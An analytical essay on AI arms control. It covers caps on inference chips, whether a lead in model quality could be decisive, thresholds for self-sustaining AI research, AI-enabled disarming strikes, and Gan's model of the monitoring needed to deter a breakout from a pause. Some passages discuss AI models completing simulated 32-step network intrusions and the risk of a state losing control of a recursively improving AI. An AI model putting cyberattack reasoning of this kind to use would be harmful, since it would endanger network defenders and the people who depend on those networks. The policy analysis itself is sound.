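ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded in November 2026 that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That finding is some evidence against the lowest exponents. But Claude also improved over the year, so it is unclear how much of the speedup came from more copies and how much from better ones.

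The table shows how much depends on the exponent.

| Exponent α | Output with ten times the copies | Copies needed to offset a model twice as productive | Copies needed to offset a model three times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Lanchester) | 100 times | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 1 (no diminishing returns) | 10 times | 2 times | 3 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.43 | 2.7 times | 5 times | 13 times |
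| 0.19 | 1.5 times | 40 times | About 350 times |

Suppose one state runs 100,000 copies of a model and its rival runs 10,000 copies of a model that is four times as productive. If output equals productivity times the number of copies raised to an exponent of 0.5, the first state's output is 316 and the rival's is 400, so the rival leads with a tenth of the copies. The first state would need 160,000 copies to match the rival. With an exponent of one, the first state would produce two and a half times as much as its rival. The two are equal when the exponent is about 0.6.

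Under this formula, a state with enough copies can always catch up, which overstates what copies can do for some tasks. Suppose an attack on a network takes 32 steps, and any failed step alerts the defenders and ends the attempt. A model that succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time completes the attack in 19 percent of its attempts, while one that succeeds 70 percent of the time completes it about once in 90,000 attempts. The weaker model would need about 19,500 attempts to match the stronger model's chance of success in a single attempt, and the defenders would probably have changed their network long before then.

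The difference nearly disappears if the attacker can repeat a failed step without being noticed. The weaker model then needs an average of 46 tries to get through all 32 steps, and the stronger one needs 34. But if even one step is beyond the weaker model's ability, it cannot finish even with retries, and more chips would not help.

The number of copies and the amount of inference compute matter most when both sides' models can do the work, the work divides into separate pieces, and each piece can be checked easily, as in searching millions of programs for familiar kinds of flaw. Model quality is most important when only the better model can manage one of the steps, or when the work requires a long series of steps with no chance to retry. Many tasks fall between these cases, and longer reasoning can then partly make up for a weaker model.

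### The case for limiting inference chips

A cap on the chips that run models would limit how many copies a state could run at once and how many long projects those copies could finish. It would also slow a state that broke an agreement by secretly training a better model, because the state would still need chips to use that model widely. Ord similarly points out that if most of the cost of using a model comes from running it, a thief who steals the weights still has to pay most of that cost.

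The cap would do little about tasks that a state needs to do only a few times. Ord warns that someone could use as much as 100,000 times the usual inference on a few important tasks and get results that normally require a much better model. Ordinary attacks on computer networks also need few chips. Bowley reports that Opus 4.6's best attempt on AISI's simulated company used 100 million tokens, cost about $80 and took about ten hours. By the simple method, a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that MIRI's draft agreement would leave unmonitored, could run about eight such attempts at once. A realistic estimate would be lower, but any limit that left governments and companies with useful computing power would still allow a handful of attacks.

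A fixed cap would also weaken over time, as a cap on training does. If the computation needed to run a model of a given ability fell 3.2-fold a year, as fast as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates the price fell, a fixed stock of chips could run about 100 times as many models of that ability after four years. At the low end of the estimate, it could run about five times as many.

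Inspectors would find inference harder to monitor than large training runs. Training benefits from having many chips in one place, but Ord points out that developers can spread inference over many smaller sites. Baker and colleagues describe methods for verifying both uses, but these are meant for thousands of chips running for several months. A limit on a state's total stock of chips would not require inspectors to tell the two uses apart, and it would also restrain training and research experiments.

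Such a limit would be expensive, because most inference serves ordinary customers. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the world was processing about 5 billion tokens a second. Demand appeared to be growing about tenfold a year, but the capacity to serve it, for a model of fixed size, was growing only 3.4-fold. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic had already reduced some customers' quotas at busy times, and that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced in January 2026 that it would spend up to $56 billion that year to expand production. A cap would raise prices further and push many customers towards smaller models.

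Exempting commercial chips would make the cap cheaper but much less useful, because a government could take over chips that were serving customers and load a different model onto them. Karnofsky, borrowing an image from Shulman, compared a world with many chips and few advanced AI systems to dry tinder, since anyone who controlled enough of the chips could create many copies of such a system.

An equal cap would hurt the state with more chips the most, because it would have to give up its advantage in numbers. Under the output formula, two sides with the same number of copies would differ in output only if their models differed in productivity. If one side's model were three times as productive, that side would produce three times as much, and the other could no longer make up the difference by buying chips.

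## Whether a lead in model quality can be decisive

Developers can build much better models under a fixed cap on compute, as long as algorithmic efficiency keeps growing. The third premise of the argument from SALT is that this improvement can give one party a decisive advantage. For that to happen, a better model has to give its owner an advantage, the advantage has to last for some time, and the owner has to use that time to turn it into the power to coerce a rival.

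Few people dispute that a better model is an advantage. How long the advantage lasts depends on how soon the rival can build an equal model or find some other defence.

### Theories of a decisive lead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage" in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, using it for a lead large enough to let one project dominate the world completely. In his account, whether a project gains such a lead depends heavily on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this takes days, the leading project will probably finish before any other has started, but if it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

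*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries even though they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, and might come from a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also remove the nuclear threat, for example by revealing the position of every missile submarine, and would leave rivals subject to the leading state's will.

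In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the main route to a monopoly is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. The paper imagines an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed and runs as 10,000 copies, which equals a million researchers in working time. Its argument allows for steep diminishing returns, since it claims that even a tenfold speedup in overall progress would fit a decade of AI development into a year. The paper also warns that a state attempting this at full speed would probably lose control of its AI, in which case no state would benefit from the lead.

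A speedup of this kind could make a short lead matter much more. Suppose a follower is six months behind when the leader's research becomes ten times as fast. By the time the follower reaches the same point, the leader has made progress that would have taken five years at the old pace. The follower is still only six months behind, but the gap in ability is ten times as large. With a twofold speedup, the leader would have made progress that would have taken one year at the old pace.

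Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organization, told the US Senate in 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a theoretical AI that outperforms people, might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025). His example was a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not respond in kind. Such an attack alone would not stop the victim from using nuclear weapons.

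### How long leads in AI have lasted

Huntington argued that qualitative leads disappear because rivals make the same discoveries at about the same time and because new weapons take years to produce. The first reason seems to hold for AI. On Epoch AI's index, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

Every model at the frontier was American, so this turnover is better evidence about competition between companies than between states. Chinese models were usually between four and nine months behind, and that lag matters more for a treaty between the United States and China. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test. A company or government that kept its best model to itself could hold a longer lead without anyone else knowing.

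Hacking is one example. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished it by May, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI on this test lasted only about a month. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, still got only about halfway on average. If the US government had wanted to use Mythos Preview against China, it would have had at least three months before any publicly released Chinese model came close on this test.

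A three-month lead could be long enough to do serious damage, because a hacking tool needs no factory. It could also be too short, because the victim can defend itself without an equally good model, by installing a software update that someone else has written. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that frequently updated programs such as the Chrome browser are fairly resilient, whereas operators of power grids and water systems may leave known flaws in place for years or even decades. The attacker's advantage over such a target would last as long as the flaws did, even if the target's government soon had an equally good model.

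There is no public evidence that any government used Mythos Preview to coerce a rival, so the case does not test the claim about coercion. It does support the claim that a better model can give a real but short advantage.

### Whether AI research feeds on itself

A lead of a few months would be more worrying if the leading model also sped up work on its successor. Tom Cunningham of METR and his colleagues tried to estimate how strong this effect is in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or training compute. A treaty would create a similar situation, because it would hold at least the compute fixed.

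In their model, the acceleration sustains itself if:

r × e × c > 1

Here *r* is how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, *e* is how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable, and *c* is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. The researchers put *r* at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put *c* at 6.5, which means a model gains about 6.5 points on the Epoch index each time efficiency or training compute grows 2.7-fold. The threshold for *e* is then 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15 percent more productive.

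They estimate the actual figure at about 9 percent a point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. The estimate assumes that Claude gave them no benefit in February 2025. To reach the threshold, the staff would have had to become around ten times as productive.

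Feedback below the threshold still adds to progress. At 9 percent, each improvement in algorithms would lead to another a little over half as large, and so on until the process died out. The total would be more than twice the original improvement.

The estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2 to 4 percent a point over the same 16 points. But the threshold might be too high as well. If algorithmic efficiency has been growing sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, *r* is about 1.6 and the threshold falls to between 9 and 10 percent. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold, the threshold is about 7 percent, and feedback at the estimated strength would already sustain itself.

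Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so total effort may now be growing much more than threefold a year.

Anthropic's other measures also show a growing effect, but they are hard to convert into a rate of progress. The amount of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, though more code does not necessarily mean better research. In a comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. METR's later conclusion that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier is more useful because it concerns overall progress. At that rate, a six-month lead would equal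 a year of progress at the old pace, far less than in the tenfold case.

Even a company with full access to its own data might not notice when feedback became self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold and shows that, just above it, the process can look like ordinary acceleration. Rapid progress alone is weak evidence that the threshold has been crossed, since it may come from more chips or staff.

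The acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely, at least at first, in work that a computer can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics. Hacking partly fits this description, because an attempt to break into a test network either works or fails. Military planning is much harder to check, since nobody can run thousands of wars to see which plan works best.

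### Turning a better model into power

Huntington's second reason, the delay in production, mostly does not apply to AI. A developer that has finished training a model can copy it at once to chips it already owns. A rival may therefore have no warning period between the invention of a new capability and its wide use.

A better model could help design a drone factory, but the factory would still take time to build. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, lists four determinants of non-nuclear military power: drone factories, AI, training data from combat, and the ability to organize all of these effectively. The United States had the world's most advanced AI industry when it went to war with Iran in 2026, but Ferguson argues that it lost because it lacked large AI-enabled drone and anti-drone forces. Its defense department had planned to raise military drone production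 to 300,000 by 2027, while Ukraine expected to make ten million drones in 2026.

Armed forces also have to learn how to use the AI they have. In a RAND report, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) concluded that the US military might have to change important parts of how it operates to exploit AI. According to Ferguson, manufacturers in Ukraine work directly with combat units and revise their products within weeks. A state with a slightly worse model but a military that adapts faster could therefore get more out of AI than the state with the best model.

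In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but were still "normal" technologies. They argue, according to Aalborg University's summary for students, that AI's effects will unfold gradually over decades and that existing institutions can keep people in control.

In a presentation based on the paper, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method from building products, their early adoption, and the later adaptation of people and organizations. For example, language models were an invention, and an AI code editor is a product built on them. The gap between the two is large, and tests of a model do not show whether products based on it are useful. If every new model had to pass through these stages before it affected a country's power, a lead of several months would end long before its effects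 reached most of the economy.

This is a good reason to doubt that a short lead could bring economic dominance. It is less convincing for hacking or secret weapons research, where a government might need only a few hundred specialists and a data centre. AI companies can also use a new model in their own research without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it.

RAND suggests that in some plausible scenarios, countries that lose the initial sprint to advanced AI can also overtake the winner later because they are better at withstanding AI accidents and disruption. This would not help a country that the winner had already coerced, so it matters only if the initial lead was not decisive.

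### Disarming a nuclear rival

Nuclear weapons limit what even a much stronger state can demand. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued that AI is unlikely to remove this limit. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power but can still do little to coerce it on the issues it cares about most. A state that was dominant in everything short of nuclear weapons would probably have the same difficulty.

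A lead in model quality could be decisive if AI made a disarming attack affordable. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. The leading state could then build satellites, underwater drones and missile interceptors faster than its rival could build countermeasures.

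The table sets out the main obstacles, based on the two accounts.

| Obstacle | How AI could help the attacker | How the defender could respond | Would the defender have warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Combine data from sonar, magnetic sensors and radar satellites; steer underwater drones | Decoys, jamming, patrols in protected waters | Probably, because the attacker needs many new sensors |
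| Mobile launchers | Search satellite images faster and narrow the area to attack | Netting, decoys, faster driving | Perhaps not, if the attacker already has the images |
| Missiles that survive the attack | Make interceptors cheaper and distinguish warheads from decoys | More decoys, new routes, underwater delivery | Yes, because missile defences take years to build |
| Command networks | Find and exploit software flaws | Separate backup systems, deep bunkers, orders issued in advance | Perhaps not |

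An attacker would have to overcome all four obstacles at almost the same time. A single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so missing one could be disastrous. Pimpale cites research showing that radar satellites can sometimes detect a moving submarine's wake, and suggests that lasers on satellites could find submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Winter-Levy replies that the attacker would have to track every submarine continuously across a noisy ocean while the rival tried to deceive the attacker's sensors.

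Attacking command networks might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The letter may contain instructions to retaliate. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union had a system designed to retaliate automatically if the country's leaders had been killed.

Pimpale's argument about costs is weaker than it first appears. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. Missile defence becomes attractive when the interceptor's price falls to $100,000, a hundredfold reduction. The tenfold reduction he predicts would only bring it down to the price of the missile. The attacker could then add decoys, which Winter-Levy says are often much cheaper than interceptors.

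Even a tenfold cost reduction would be difficult. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22 percent on administration and sales. If AI did all of this work for free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. To reach a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to remove roughly 70 to 80 percent of the remaining costs, including materials and assembly. Some of that is possible, because the price of components includes a lot of engineering work. For example, an instrument that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

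A government would also have to trust a plan it could not test. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon, and would launch hundreds of warheads on that basis. American leaders did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s even though it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. But some strategists see value in destroying most of a rival's arsenal, because losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A leader who agreed with them might attack while far from certain that every weapon would be destroyed.

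Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast AI progress could change their conclusion. That depends on whether the leader can turn AI into a military advantage faster than the threatened state can adapt. A better way of analysing existing satellite images and intercepted signals would be especially dangerous because the rival might not know about it. Huntington expected rivals to learn of a new weapon while the leader was still producing it, but in this case there would be no weapon to produce. The leader's armed forces would still need time to revise their plans and prepare an attack.

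A threatened rival could also attack the AI project itself. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any rival that seems close to a monopoly, starting with covert interference in training and going as far as missile strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Burying a data centre would offer some protection but could make construction take three to five times as long. Pimpale notes, however, that sabotage will achieve little once the leader has finished training a sufficiently capable model.

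Believing that a lead is decisive can cause trouble even if it isn't. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that expecting an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage could itself drive an all-out race. Daley argues that two states have a reason to warn each other of large training runs if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. If they think it might, the state ahead has little reason to join such an agreement.

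### A lead won inside a compute limit

Suppose two nuclear-armed states obey the same cap on compute, and one discovers a method that makes training ten times as efficient. By the estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, its next model would score about 15 points higher on the Epoch index. That is nearly twice the average gap Epoch AI found between the best open and closed models in 2026. Without a treaty, the rival might make up some of the difference by using more compute. Under the cap, it would have to find or steal the method, improve its models in some other way, or cheat.

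To gain a decisive advantage, the leader would have to keep both the method and the model secret. American companies have found this difficult partly because they sell access to their models, which lets others study and imitate the outputs. A government could avoid that by keeping the model for its own use, but spies could still steal the method or the model, and researchers elsewhere could make the same discovery.

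The model would also have to produce a usable advantage within the time available, on chips the leader was allowed to have. Hacking and intelligence analysis could provide such an advantage. New satellites, interceptors or large drone fleets would take too long to build unless the lead lasted for years. Faster AI research could extend the lead, but a strict cap would also limit the compute researchers need for experiments.

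The rival would then have to fail to protect itself by simpler means, such as updating its software, moving its missiles more often or sabotaging the leader's project. Finally, the leader would have to be confident that it could prevent nuclear retaliation, or be able to apply pressure that the rival would not risk nuclear war to resist.

All of this is unlikely to happen within the four to nine months by which American models have usually led Chinese ones. A state with badly maintained computer networks and no nuclear weapons would be much more vulnerable. Against a nuclear power, the danger would rise considerably if AI research became self-sustaining without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues do not think this had happened by September 2026, but they think the feedback is getting stronger and do not rule it out in the near future.

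## How much verification is enough when counts do not bound capability

A state that falls behind under an arms agreement can protect itself only if it finds out in time. No verification method detects everything, so a government has to decide how much it could miss and still be safe. For SALT, American officials adopted the standard of "adequate verification", which tolerates small violations as long as significant ones are detected in time to respond. Fetter (1998), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, adds that the response must keep the violator from benefiting.

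Nixon described an early standard for how much verification is enough in July 1969, in his *Letter From President Nixon* to Gerard Smith, four months before the SALT talks opened. He would accept limits on American forces only if the United States could detect Soviet violations "in sufficient time to protect our security interests". He accepted that complete certainty might be impossible, but he wanted the margin of uncertainty to be reasonable, and he would decide himself whether it was. He also wanted evidence he could show the public, both of Soviet violations and of Soviet compliance.

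According to SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations applied this standard. In 1977 Congress wrote "adequate verification" into the law governing the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The House had suggested "effective", but the Senate thought "adequate" was less ambiguous. Specialists avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied certainty. Lowenthal explains that they instead graded their confidence on a five-step scale from very low to high.

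Harold Brown defended SALT II to the Senate by arguing that any cheating small enough to escape notice would not matter militarily and would hardly be worth the political risk. If the Soviet Union cheated on a scale that did matter, he argued, the United States would notice in time to act.

Critics rejected this reasoning. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* lists the idea that secret gains would be insignificant among the false assumptions behind American policy, and argues that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant. Others thought that every violation mattered, because a state that tolerated small ones would lose credibility when it objected to large ones. SIPRI calls this the legalistic view and points out that monitoring sensitive enough to catch every small violation also produces more false alarms.

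The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. Eugene Rostow, the first director of its arms control agency, explained that negotiators would start with limits that were strategically significant and then work out how to verify them, even if national technical means were not enough. They would also try to prevent ambiguous situations, which create suspicion even when the other side has complied. SIPRI considered the new word little more than a symbol, since officials still had to decide how much uncertainty to accept. But starting with strategic significance addressed a weakness of SALT, whose negotiators had counted launchers partly because satellites could see them.

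### The exchange rate between units and power

Brown's argument depends on knowing how much power each unit counted by a treaty represents. If all launchers are worth about the same, a government that secretly adds 2 percent to its launchers gains about 2 percent in power. Officials can then decide how large an excess they could tolerate and design monitoring to detect anything larger.

Large stockpiles made it easier to accept imprecise verification. SIPRI describes a proposal to stop producing explosive material for nuclear weapons. Its supporters would have considered verification adequate if it could detect secret production of more than 10 percent of the American stockpile over ten years. A country could therefore have hidden production of 1 percent a year, which over the decade would have been enough for at least 1,000 weapons. That might have made little difference to the military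 balance, but Brown warned that a president who called such verification adequate would probably end up on the front page of the New York Times. In 1992 the CIA could estimate Russia's stockpile only to within about 5,000 weapons, and Fetter noted that there was little pressure to improve the estimate while the stockpiles were so large.

A violation of the same size can matter more if each counted item comes to provide more capability. Suppose the Soviet Union had hidden 50 missile launchers throughout the 1970s. In 1972 they would mostly have held single-warhead missiles, adding about 50 warheads to a force of 2,550, or 2 percent. By 1979 they could have held SS-18s with ten warheads each, adding 500 warheads to a force of 6,700, or about 7 percent. The newer warheads were also more accurate. An American official who had correctly judged 50 hidden launchers insignificant in 1972 would have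 needed to reconsider by 1979.

Hidden AI chips would gain value in much the same way. MIRI's draft agreement would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, then about two years after the treaty began, a secret run a tenth that size would produce a model as capable as the largest legal run could have produced at the start.

Legal developers would benefit from better algorithms too, so the largest legal run would still have ten times the effective compute of the secret one. If the parties want to stay level with each other, the secret run therefore matters no more than before. But if they want to prevent anyone from building a model above a certain ability, inspectors must find smaller and smaller runs as algorithms improve.

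A changing exchange rate also lets a party gain as much by complying as it could by cheating. Soviet strategic warheads increased by about 4,150 between 1972 and 1979, while the number of missile launchers barely changed. To add that many warheads on single-warhead missiles, the Soviet Union would have needed over 4,000 illegal launchers, far too many to hide. Brown's argument was sound for that kind of cheating, but nearly all of the actual increase was legal.

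Under a compute cap, a developer that secretly exceeded the limit tenfold would have the same effective compute as a compliant developer whose algorithm was ten times as efficient. Inspectors might catch the violation, but they would correctly certify the developer with the better algorithm. Even without a single large discovery, efficiency that tripled every year would increase tenfold in about 25 months. Because the test of adequate verification concerns only violations, an agreement could pass it every year while the balance between the parties changed completely.

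Officials can safely overlook a small violation only if they know it adds little capability, and knowing that it involves few chips is not enough. If they can't tell, they have to either investigate nearly every discrepancy and accept more false alarms, or set limits low enough to leave a wide margin for error. MIRI chose the second approach when it proposed a cap below the scale of some existing models.

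### How much monitoring deters a breakout

Gan calculates how much monitoring a temporary pause in AI development would need. His model also assigns a value to time, which the test of adequate verification includes but does not quantify.

In the model, two countries agree to stop improving their AI, but each can secretly continue. In Gan's main example, the outcome is worth 2.5 to each country if both comply (*C*) and 1.0 if both race (*R*). If one country breaks the agreement and the other doesn't respond, the first gets 3.2 (*T*) and the second gets 0.6.

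Monitoring would detect a breakout at an average rate of *m* findings per month. The response window, *w*, is the number of months in which a response would still help. The chance of discovering a breakout in time is then:

P = 1 − e<sup>−mw</sup>

If the other country discovers the breakout in time, it restarts its own programme and both end up racing. The cheater therefore gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if it does not, compared with a certain 2.5 for complying. The gamble stops being worthwhile when the chance of discovery reaches 0.7 divided by 2.2, or 32 percent. In general, the monitoring rate has to satisfy:

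m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]

ξ measures the temptation to break out and is about 0.38 in the example. With a 12-month window, deterrence requires 0.032 findings per month. At that rate, discovering a secret programme would take 31 months on average.

Deterrence is a much weaker standard than reliable detection. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that tried to break out would succeed 68 percent of the time, but the agreement holds because the possible gain is not worth the risk. SIPRI described the same choice in debates over nuclear tests, where a government might demand a 90 percent chance of detection if it wanted to be sure of detecting a test, but might settle for 30 percent if it only wanted to deter testing.

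Suppose the parties instead want to hold the chance of a successful breakout to 5 percent. They would need 0.25 findings per month by Gan's formula, nearly eight times as many as for deterrence. But monitoring at a rate of *m* lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and complying is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither would accept a rate above 0.056. Even at that rate, a breakout would succeed about half the time.

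The result also depends heavily on the value of a successful breakout. If that value rose from 3.2 to more than about 3.9, deterrence would cost more than the countries were willing to pay, even with the full 12-month window. A new algorithm that raised the value of a breakout could therefore end the agreement even if the number of chips and the length of the window stayed the same.

### A window that shrinks during the agreement

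Because chips accumulate during the pause, a follower that breaks out later needs less time to catch up. The table shows how the response window shrinks and how this changes the monitoring requirement. The last column applies Gan's formula to a 95 percent chance of timely discovery.

| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Findings per month needed to deter | Findings per month needed for 95 percent detection |
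|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 0.29 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 0.35 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 0.42 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.52 |

The monitoring needed for deterrence exceeds the affordable maximum of 0.056 after about 19 months, when the window falls below 6.9 months. If the countries never increased their monitoring, the chance of discovering a breakout in time would fall from 32 percent to 17 percent over two years.

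A fixed deadline for detection would fail too. Suppose the treaty requires inspectors to discover any breakout within a year, which is just soon enough when the pause begins. A country that breaks out 12 months into the pause needs only 8.6 months to catch up, so inspectors who discover the breakout after ten months would meet the deadline but still be too late.

The window must also leave time to respond. If a country needs two months to restart its programme after a discovery, the agreement lasts about 11 months instead of 19. Daley similarly argues that if inspectors discover a prohibited training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the discovery provides information but comes too late to serve as a warning.

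Gan suggests a detection standard that tightens over time, or an earlier scheduled end to the pause. The parties could also commit to equal safety research. In his example, this commitment makes complying safer and so more valuable, which extends the agreement to about 25 months.

### Rivals of nearly equal strength

In the main example, one country is clearly ahead, and the other starts six months behind with far less computing power. The second country makes most of its early progress by copying. Copying slows down as that country gets closer to the leader, so it needs 12 months to close the gap.

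A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than the two countries would pay at the assumed cost.

If the two countries are also equally capable, a secret programme puts the cheater ahead immediately, and monitoring cannot prevent this. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would be decisive, measured in months of progress at full speed. If a six-month lead is decisive, the agreement cannot be supported from the first day, because the window is shorter than the 6.9 months needed. If the lead must be 12 months, the agreement can last about 12 months, and if it must be 18 months, the agreement can last about 23.

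Cheaper monitoring would help a great deal. Gan's formula implies that if monitoring cost half as much, even the agreement with a decisive lead of six months could last about 11 months.

These results make the dispute over decisive leads relevant to verification. If AI advantages take years to turn into military power, the parties have time to detect and respond to a violation, so fairly modest monitoring may be enough. But if a few months of extra progress could decide the outcome, near-equal rivals might be unable to accept any monitoring that would work.

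### What the model assumes

Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values he places on survival and strategic control. He also chose the cost of monitoring, and took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project.

The main example may also overstate the danger from the follower. It treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic loss. But in one of Gan's simulations, a leader that waited out the full 36-month pause still reached AI better than top human experts before the follower did. If only reaching that level first mattered, the follower's breakout would not be decisive.

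The example may be too optimistic in other respects, because it assumes that a country would respond to a breakout. Gan also tried the higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race from the start carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At those risks, the leader would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart would not be believable for about the first six months, so even perfect detection would not deter cheating.

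Even if the parties froze their chips, better algorithms could shrink the response window by letting a secret programme catch up sooner. This is an inference from Gan's model, not one of his results. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it doubles about every seven and a half months, not much slower than the six-month doubling he assumes for chips.

This would happen only if useful methods kept appearing during the pause, perhaps from safety research or from small experiments that nobody monitored. A freeze on research compute would probably slow their discovery. If efficiency grew by only 17 percent a year, it would take over four years to double, and the window would change little during the pause.

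More efficient algorithms could also make monitoring more expensive, since a secret programme would need fewer chips and be harder to find. Gan holds this cost constant, but in his main example, doubling it makes the agreement unsupportable from the start.

### Who decides what is adequate

A calculation can show how likely inspectors are to catch a violation, but governments still have to decide what chance they will accept. Daley describes the talks on a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were useful because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. But both numbers reflected political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, rather than technical calculations. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban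 underground tests.

Opponents of a complete ban also had a valid technical argument. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off inside a large underground cavity. How much this mattered depended on the local geology, the difficulty of digging the cavity and other traces the work would leave. The science alone could not settle which standard of verification was right. Opponents emphasized the assumptions that made cheating look easy, while supporters emphasized the difficulties and the consequences of getting caught.

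Daley expects the same dispute over compute thresholds. Negotiators would have to decide how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to find, how reliably and how soon. They would also have to decide when better algorithms had made the threshold obsolete. Opponents could cite every possible way of cheating as proof that the agreement could not be verified. Because the capability achievable with a given amount of compute would keep changing, they would have a new argument each year, and some of these arguments would be correct.

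Fetter could not say in general whether one hidden nuclear weapon or a hundred would be significant, or whether timely warning meant a day or a year. He therefore proposed first finding out what verification could achieve, then asking what political conditions and safeguards would make that enough. A fairly low standard of verification might be enough if states were willing to punish violators together, or if they expected any advantage from cheating to be short-lived. Technical breakthroughs that made cheating easier would require a higher standard.

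Demanding more verification can make an agreement harder to reach. Inspectors who check a data centre's records might also learn how quickly a state can mobilize its chips, or how a leading laboratory organizes its work. Daley describes a cycle in which a state that fears spying restricts access, which makes its compliance less certain. Critics in the other country use that uncertainty to demand stricter verification, which increases the fear of spying. Gan's model includes the resources spent on monitoring but not the secrets that inspections might reveal, so the feasible amount of monitoring could be lower than he calculates.

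Daley recommends that experts from both sides test possible methods before governments settle their positions, and publish how uncertain the results are. An international group of scientists spent two decades doing this for nuclear tests. He thinks work on AI would need much shorter cycles because the technology changes quickly.

### Whether more dangerous weapons get stricter verification

*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, tests the expectation that states accept stricter verification when the weapons are more dangerous. It uses 31 arms control agreements in a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University. The paper scores each agreement from 0 to 100 on six features, giving the most weight to the number of verification mechanisms and how much access inspectors had. The other four are whether inspections were automatic, which stages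 of a weapon's life they covered, whether the inspectors were independent, and any provisions on national technical means.

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk weapons, but there were large exceptions.

| Agreement | Verification score |
|---|---|
| START | 58.7 |
| New START | 56.8 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 53.7 |
| 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran | 48.8 |
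| Open Skies Treaty | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 |

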